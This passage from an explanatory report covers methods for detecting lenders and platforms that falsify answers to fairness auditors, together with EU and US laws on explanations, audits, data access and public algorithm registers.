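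is enough, where $\delta$ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the sample. A smaller margin might also be enough, so the theorem doesn't give the minimum number of lies.

Suppose the regulator allows a gap of five points. If the lender knew which 400 applications were in the sample, it could pass by altering ten answers, or 2.5%. If the sample is hidden, a 95% chance of passing requires a margin of about 21 points below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is five. The best the lender can do is erase the whole gap by altering 100 of the 2,000 answers, or 5%. That is ten times as many altered answers but only twice the share, and the chance of detection depends on the share. With 50 check questions, that chance rises from 72% to 92%.

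Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. With 50 check questions, the chances of detection included:

| Data | Groups compared by | Known sample | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

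The near-doubling follows from the set-up. In all seven reported comparisons, the safety margin was larger than the allowed gap, so when the sample was hidden, the provider removed its whole gap instead of half. A larger sample would need a smaller margin, so hiding it would have less effect. The social media result is poor because the gap was under one point and the smallest group made up only 8% of the posts, so the provider needed very few lies.

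The overhead is small. Reading one answer from the smallest database tested, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and used eight kilobytes of data. Reading one from an eight-gigabyte database took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation, and the lender also has to run its model on 2,000 applications instead of 400.

In the retrieval method that Godinot and colleagues use, each reply contains an encrypted column of the database. An auditor with the key could decrypt the whole column, although they state that the auditor learns only the answers it selects. A lender worried about its trade secrets might want a method that reveals only those answers. The auditor could instead send encrypted applications directly to the model, which would make the shared candidate set unnecessary. But running a model on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes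 to the model.

### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor without decision letters may still know the correct answers from another source, such as records of which borrowers repaid loans elsewhere. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to judge whether a provider's answers are plausible. Changing answers to make an unfair model look fair tends to make them less accurate. The auditor therefore counts the errors and suspects manipulation if there are too many.

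The regulator must keep its data private, which rules out public datasets. If the lender knows the data and how many errors the regulator will accept, it can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass the audit.

Even when the audit uses private data, a lender can lie without being caught, because its model also makes honest mistakes. Suppose the regulator accepts up to 80 errors in 400 answers and the lender's honest answers contain 60. The lender can falsify 20 of its correct answers without exceeding the limit, exactly enough to erase its ten-point gap.

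In tests on census records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then limited the number of errors allowed and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. For smile recognition, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero. In the other three cases, a provider could still hide part of the gap even in large audits. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an auditor can insist on very few errors. Lending probably resembles the other cases because loan repayment is hard to predict.

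### Comparison with what users received

Customers can also donate records of the decisions they received, which the auditor compares with the answers from the audit channel. Researchers who compared TikTok's official data channel with its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections found large discrepancies. The donors don't have to be typical customers, because the auditor compares each record with the answer to the same query. But the comparison may miss the falsification if the lender falsifies answers mainly about people unlike the donors.

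Unlike simple check questions, the method of Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues allows for records that don't match the audit channel perfectly. A decision letter might not state the applicant's gender, so the auditor has to guess it from the name. Wrong guesses can produce mismatches even if the lender is honest. If the matching is right with probability $p$ and the provider alters a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches is

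$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

Suppose the regulator compares 127 records and the matching is 94.2% accurate. An honest lender would produce about seven mismatches. If the regulator flags only lenders with more than 12, it will wrongly accuse about 3% of honest lenders. It will catch 94% of lenders that alter 10% of the answers, and about half of those that alter 5%. In an experiment on census data with the same number of comparisons and matching accuracy, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time.

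The regulator has to estimate the accuracy of its matching without the lender's help. Otherwise the lender could exaggerate the expected error rate and pass off its lies as matching errors.

The method also includes an ordinary fairness test. If the lender alters only a few answers, it may still fail that test, and if it alters enough to pass, the mismatches may expose it. A regulator can then distinguish a lender that only discriminates from one that also lies about it, and the lying may call for a different penalty.

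### Unannounced testing

An auditor can also pose as an ordinary customer, so that the provider has no reason to change its answers. The auditor doesn't need to know any answers in advance, but the queries have to blend in with those of real customers, which four hundred applications from one address in an afternoon would not do.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading the audit among organisations such as hospitals and employers, which have realistic cases of their own. Each one queries the model and shares only its totals for each group. The researchers assume that the provider can't distinguish these queries from normal use.

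Sharing the work creates a new risk, because a participant may secretly be working for the provider. In a simulation with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones got a model with a true gap of 23 points to pass by inventing their totals. Biswas and colleagues therefore run the audit in rounds, limit how many queries each participant can report per round, and give less weight to anyone whose totals are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. However, Biswas and colleagues assumed that the dishonest participants didn't coordinate, and models close to the limit remained hard to judge.

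Unannounced tests suit services that answer anyone, such as a chatbot or a content filter, better than a lender that checks credit records.

### What can still go unnoticed

| Method | What it relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check questions | Known decisions from the live system that the provider can't pick out | A small number of altered answers |
| Oblivious audit | The same, and a candidate set that resembles real applicants | Lies across the whole set that happen to avoid the check questions |
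| Private knowledge | Correct answers that the provider doesn't have | Lies that look like ordinary errors |
| Donated records | Genuine records and an independent estimate of matching errors | Lies too rare to stand out from those errors |
| Unannounced testing | Queries that look like normal use | Special treatment, if the provider recognises the auditor |

All of these methods look for false or specially prepared answers. A provider can also mislead an auditor while giving everyone the same answers. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers a platform that knows exactly how an auditor will score its content. If the score depends on wording, the platform can replace one hateful post with another that means the same but scores lower. To prevent this, the auditor would need a score that stays the same when only the wording changes.

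*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a similar problem with the choice of model. The lender could train 100 equally accurate models and keep the one that happens to score best on the regulator's measure. It wouldn't need to alter any answers, and rerunning its code on its data would produce the same model. The paper proposes that the lender register in advance its plan for choosing a model, so that an auditor with the code and the training data can check whether the lender followed it.

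## What do laws require to be disclosed, and what have they produced?

A lender with something to hide has no reason to commit to its model or admit an auditor unless the law requires it. By December 2026, laws in Europe and the United States required some providers to explain decisions to the people affected, and others to submit to audits or share data with researchers. Some governments also list their own systems in public registers. Where researchers and public auditors have measured compliance, they have mostly found it poor.

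### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The customer, known in court as CK, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

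The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it showed her a score that indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain a refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR, but the bureau gave her no more information. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the bureau had done enough.

CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert said the bureau would have to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

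The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision, but described something much shorter than the expert's list. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from giving an explanation.

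The judges also suggested that an adequate explanation of a credit score might include how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The fictional lender could comply by telling its refused applicant that it had used their income and payment history, and that it would have approved them if they had missed no payments.

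The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the bureau seems to have shown her one profile and given the operator another. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if so, the bureau had to explain the difference. However, the judgment doesn't give CK the expert's means of checking that explanation. She can demand and correct her own data, but she has only the bureau's description of the rule, and post-hoc explanations are weak evidence of what a model did.

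### Who weighs the trade secret

The bureau's main defence was that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this defence, since it generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), EU law rules out a blanket exclusion of this kind. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant sees.

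This arrangement is close to the one de Laat proposed, with full access for an oversight body and an explanation for the person affected. It partly makes up for CK's inability to check the bureau's account herself, because an authority that has the real method can compare it with that account. But an applicant has to complain first, and few people would go to court over a small loan. CK was still waiting for an adequate explanation more than five years after she won.

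Later cases have been slow too, and the four German claims against SCHUFA have gone back for rehearing. Such litigation also reveals little about how companies answer ordinary requests. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) raises the concern that companies will send answers that satisfy a lawyer but tell the applicant almost nothing.

### Three overlapping rights

The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. A lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in an earlier case about SCHUFA, by ruling that a bureau's score is an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Two newer laws go further.

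| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A computer alone makes a decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a human to deal with, and a review of the decision | 20 November 2026 |
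| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027 |

The credit directive may be the most useful of these for a refused borrower, because it combines the explanation with a right to have the lender review the decision. The right is two weeks old, so there are no results yet.

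Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, even if it bought the system from someone else (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right to an explanation still applies when a human makes the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but, as Leaseurope notes, excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

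Article 86 of the EU's AI Act still formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date announced in guidance from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties for them. Those sections now apply to credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told to wait.

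The lawmakers' stated reason, in the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

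Even after 2027, Article 86 will mostly fill gaps, because it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, interprets this in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it covers the decision. BEUC wants official guidelines under which a person would first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggested a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. It also wants companies to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know that a system assessed them.

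### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its score. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Under separate rules, when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

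The notices have an advantage over the European rights because they reach applicants who would never have thought to complain. They also name the reporting company, so someone with a false record knows where to get it corrected. But lenders choose their own method for picking the reasons, and that choice can change which reasons are listed, so even a notice that arrives on time can name the wrong factor. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, reported that its examiners had told some lenders to test whether their methods picked out the true principal reasons.

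In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. The changes narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, prohibit certain credit programmes meant to reduce racial and other disparities, and end liability for disparate impact, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A policy has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The National Urban League and an association of community lenders and developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October to stop the changes. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The CFPB maintains that the statute never provided for disparate-impact liability.

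The three changes under challenge limit what a regulator can do with an audit, though none of them concerns refusal notices. Suppose an American lender takes points off for certain neighbourhoods, which produces a ten-point gap between groups A and B. Under the old rule, a regulator who measured that gap could require the lender to justify the policy. The new rule requires evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, such as a choice of neighbourhoods that makes sense only as a substitute for race. Outside testing can measure the gap well but is a poor way to establish intent. Other laws, including some state laws, may still apply.

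Colorado has tried a broader approach. In 2024 it passed a law on high-risk AI decisions in areas such as lending and employment, then postponed it in 2025. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that the state's Department of Law had adopted detailed rules on automated decisions. The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, so they cover decisions about existing borrowers as well as applicants, and they specify when a company may decline a request for human review. It is too early to say whether companies will comply.

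### New York's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on mandatory audits comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

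The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of them:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

This ratio should be at least 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 400 applicants, that could exclude a group of seven. This makes statistical sense because a sample of seven provides very little information, but it also means that the smallest groups may never appear in a published audit.

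The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the figure may be used as evidence in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. The city was relying on publicity, so the law could work only if employers published their results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents New York City requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the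 law. The paper's title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell which.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them didn't reach the right place.

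Relying on complaints was always likely to fail here. Rejected candidates have no reason to complain about a tool they've never heard of, and the notice that should have told them was one of the documents employers weren't publishing.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around the new audit market. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who should count as an auditor. Groves and colleagues also blame lobbying that narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt.

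### Audits and data access for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including those from their algorithms, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and the company must publish the report. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

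The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, many of them by the large accounting firms. For each duty, they record whether an outside firm thought the platform had complied. But these audits start from a risk assessment that the platform wrote, so they may show that the company followed a reasonable process without measuring how much harm the algorithm does. The audits will soon matter for the AI Act too, because its 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, makes the platforms' risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining any AI system built into their services.

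Researchers who meet certain conditions have a separate right to collect publicly accessible data from a platform. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to internal data, such as the settings missing from X's published code. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The platform may object that access would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to supply the data.

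Platforms have often made it difficult for researchers to access data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed cumbersome procedures that could leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation into X, it fined the company €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Its reasons included obstacles to researchers' access to public data, a deficient database of advertisements, and a paid blue checkmark that misled users about which accounts X had verified. The Commission's finding this month about Meta's scam advertisements is still preliminary.

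The Act has led to a substantial penalty, which New York's law had not done in its first two years. This is partly because the Commission investigates on its own initiative and can demand internal documents, whereas New York's department waited for complaints.

Auditors in Europe can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a new exception in the AI Act that lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymous data would not work. They must secure the data and delete them afterwards. The exception doesn't require anyone to look for bias, so a lender can still choose not to measure its gap.

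### How complete are the public registers?

The public can use a register to find out whether an algorithmic system exists. The Netherlands opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022. Its entries describe a system's purpose, data and legal basis, and they can remain after a project ends, as the entry for Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model has.

In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or testing. They reported 433, of which only about 5% were in the register. The law did not require registration at the time. For more than half of the systems in use, the organisations had not assessed the risks.

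Britain made disclosure of algorithmic tools compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that deals with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025.

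Both registers have grown since those counts. Readers can't judge how complete a register is from the number of entries alone, because unregistered systems don't appear in it. The Dutch Court of Audit counted systems independently and compared its total with the register's, so the Dutch figure does indicate completeness. Britain's 33 records are harder to judge because the committee had no full list to compare them with, though central government probably used more than 33 such tools.

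The EU is building its own database of high-risk AI systems. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk category may decide that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system, but *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the July amendment greatly reduced what the entry has to contain. Outsiders would most want to read these entries in full, because only the provider has judged the system harmless.

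### The charge of audit-washing

An audit can also make things worse by giving false reassurance. Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* and argue that audits without clear standards may shield harmful systems from scrutiny, as greenwashing shields polluters.

The American company HireVue, which assesses job candidates through video interviews, became a standard example. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found no problem with the fairness of its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected in *Independent Auditors Are Struggling to Hold AI Companies Accountable* (2021) that the audit covered only one use of the product, assessments for early-career candidates, and that HireVue had presented it as a broader endorsement. The auditor may have done careful work, but HireVue chose what the audit would cover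 and how to announce the result.

One way to make audits more reliable is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. The strongest evidence for this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

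The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish which mattered most, and pollution is easier to remeasure than fairness. But none of the audit laws described here goes nearly as far as the experiment did. New York bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The Digital Services Act bars firms that sold the platform related services in the previous year, forbids fees that depend on the result, and requires a change of auditor after ten years. Under both laws, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Voluntary arrangements may be weaker still. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

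Even an independent auditor can reach almost any verdict if free to choose the measure, the sample and the pass mark, and two honest auditors can disagree because they tested different things. Common standards would help. Financial auditors work to accounting rules that define a correct balance sheet, but auditors of algorithms have few such rules, and Europe's slow progress on AI standards suggests that agreement will take years. Even with a standard, a provider that knows the exact test can prepare for it.

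Publishing an audit's methods is the cheapest remedy. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates with computer games. The auditors examined its source code and confirmed that it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before use. Pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees co-wrote the paper, an arrangement that critics distrust. But readers can see what the auditors tested and what they left out, including whether the games predict job performance, so they can dispute the audit in more detail than a press release would allow.

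### Does any law accept cryptographic evidence?

None of the transparency laws described here names a commitment or a zero-knowledge proof as a way to comply. General rules on electronic evidence are more useful, at least for commitments. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by a supervised provider, shows the correct date and that the stamped data have not changed since. If the fictional lender had the hash of its model stamped in January, an opponent who claimed that the file dated from June would have to prove it. Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let an expert certify in writing that a copy of electronic data is genuine, typically by comparing hashes, instead of testifying.

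These rules cover the date and integrity of a file. They don't establish that the lender used the stamped model to refuse a particular applicant, which requires a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from sealed hardware. The 2024 revision of eIDAS does mention zero-knowledge proofs, but as a way for people to prove facts about themselves from a digital wallet without revealing their documents. A court could probably still hear an expert explain a proof about a lender's model and decide how much weight to give it, as it does with other technical evidence.

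Such a proof would not count as an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because if a formula is too hard for an applicant to understand, a cryptographic proof certainly is. But it could support the claim that an explanation describes the rule "actually applied". If the bureau had sent CK and the mobile operator proofs about the same committed model and the same data, it could not have shown her a good score while giving the operator a bad one. A company still can't legally offer a proof in place of disclosure. When it claims a trade secret under the GDPR, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or the court.
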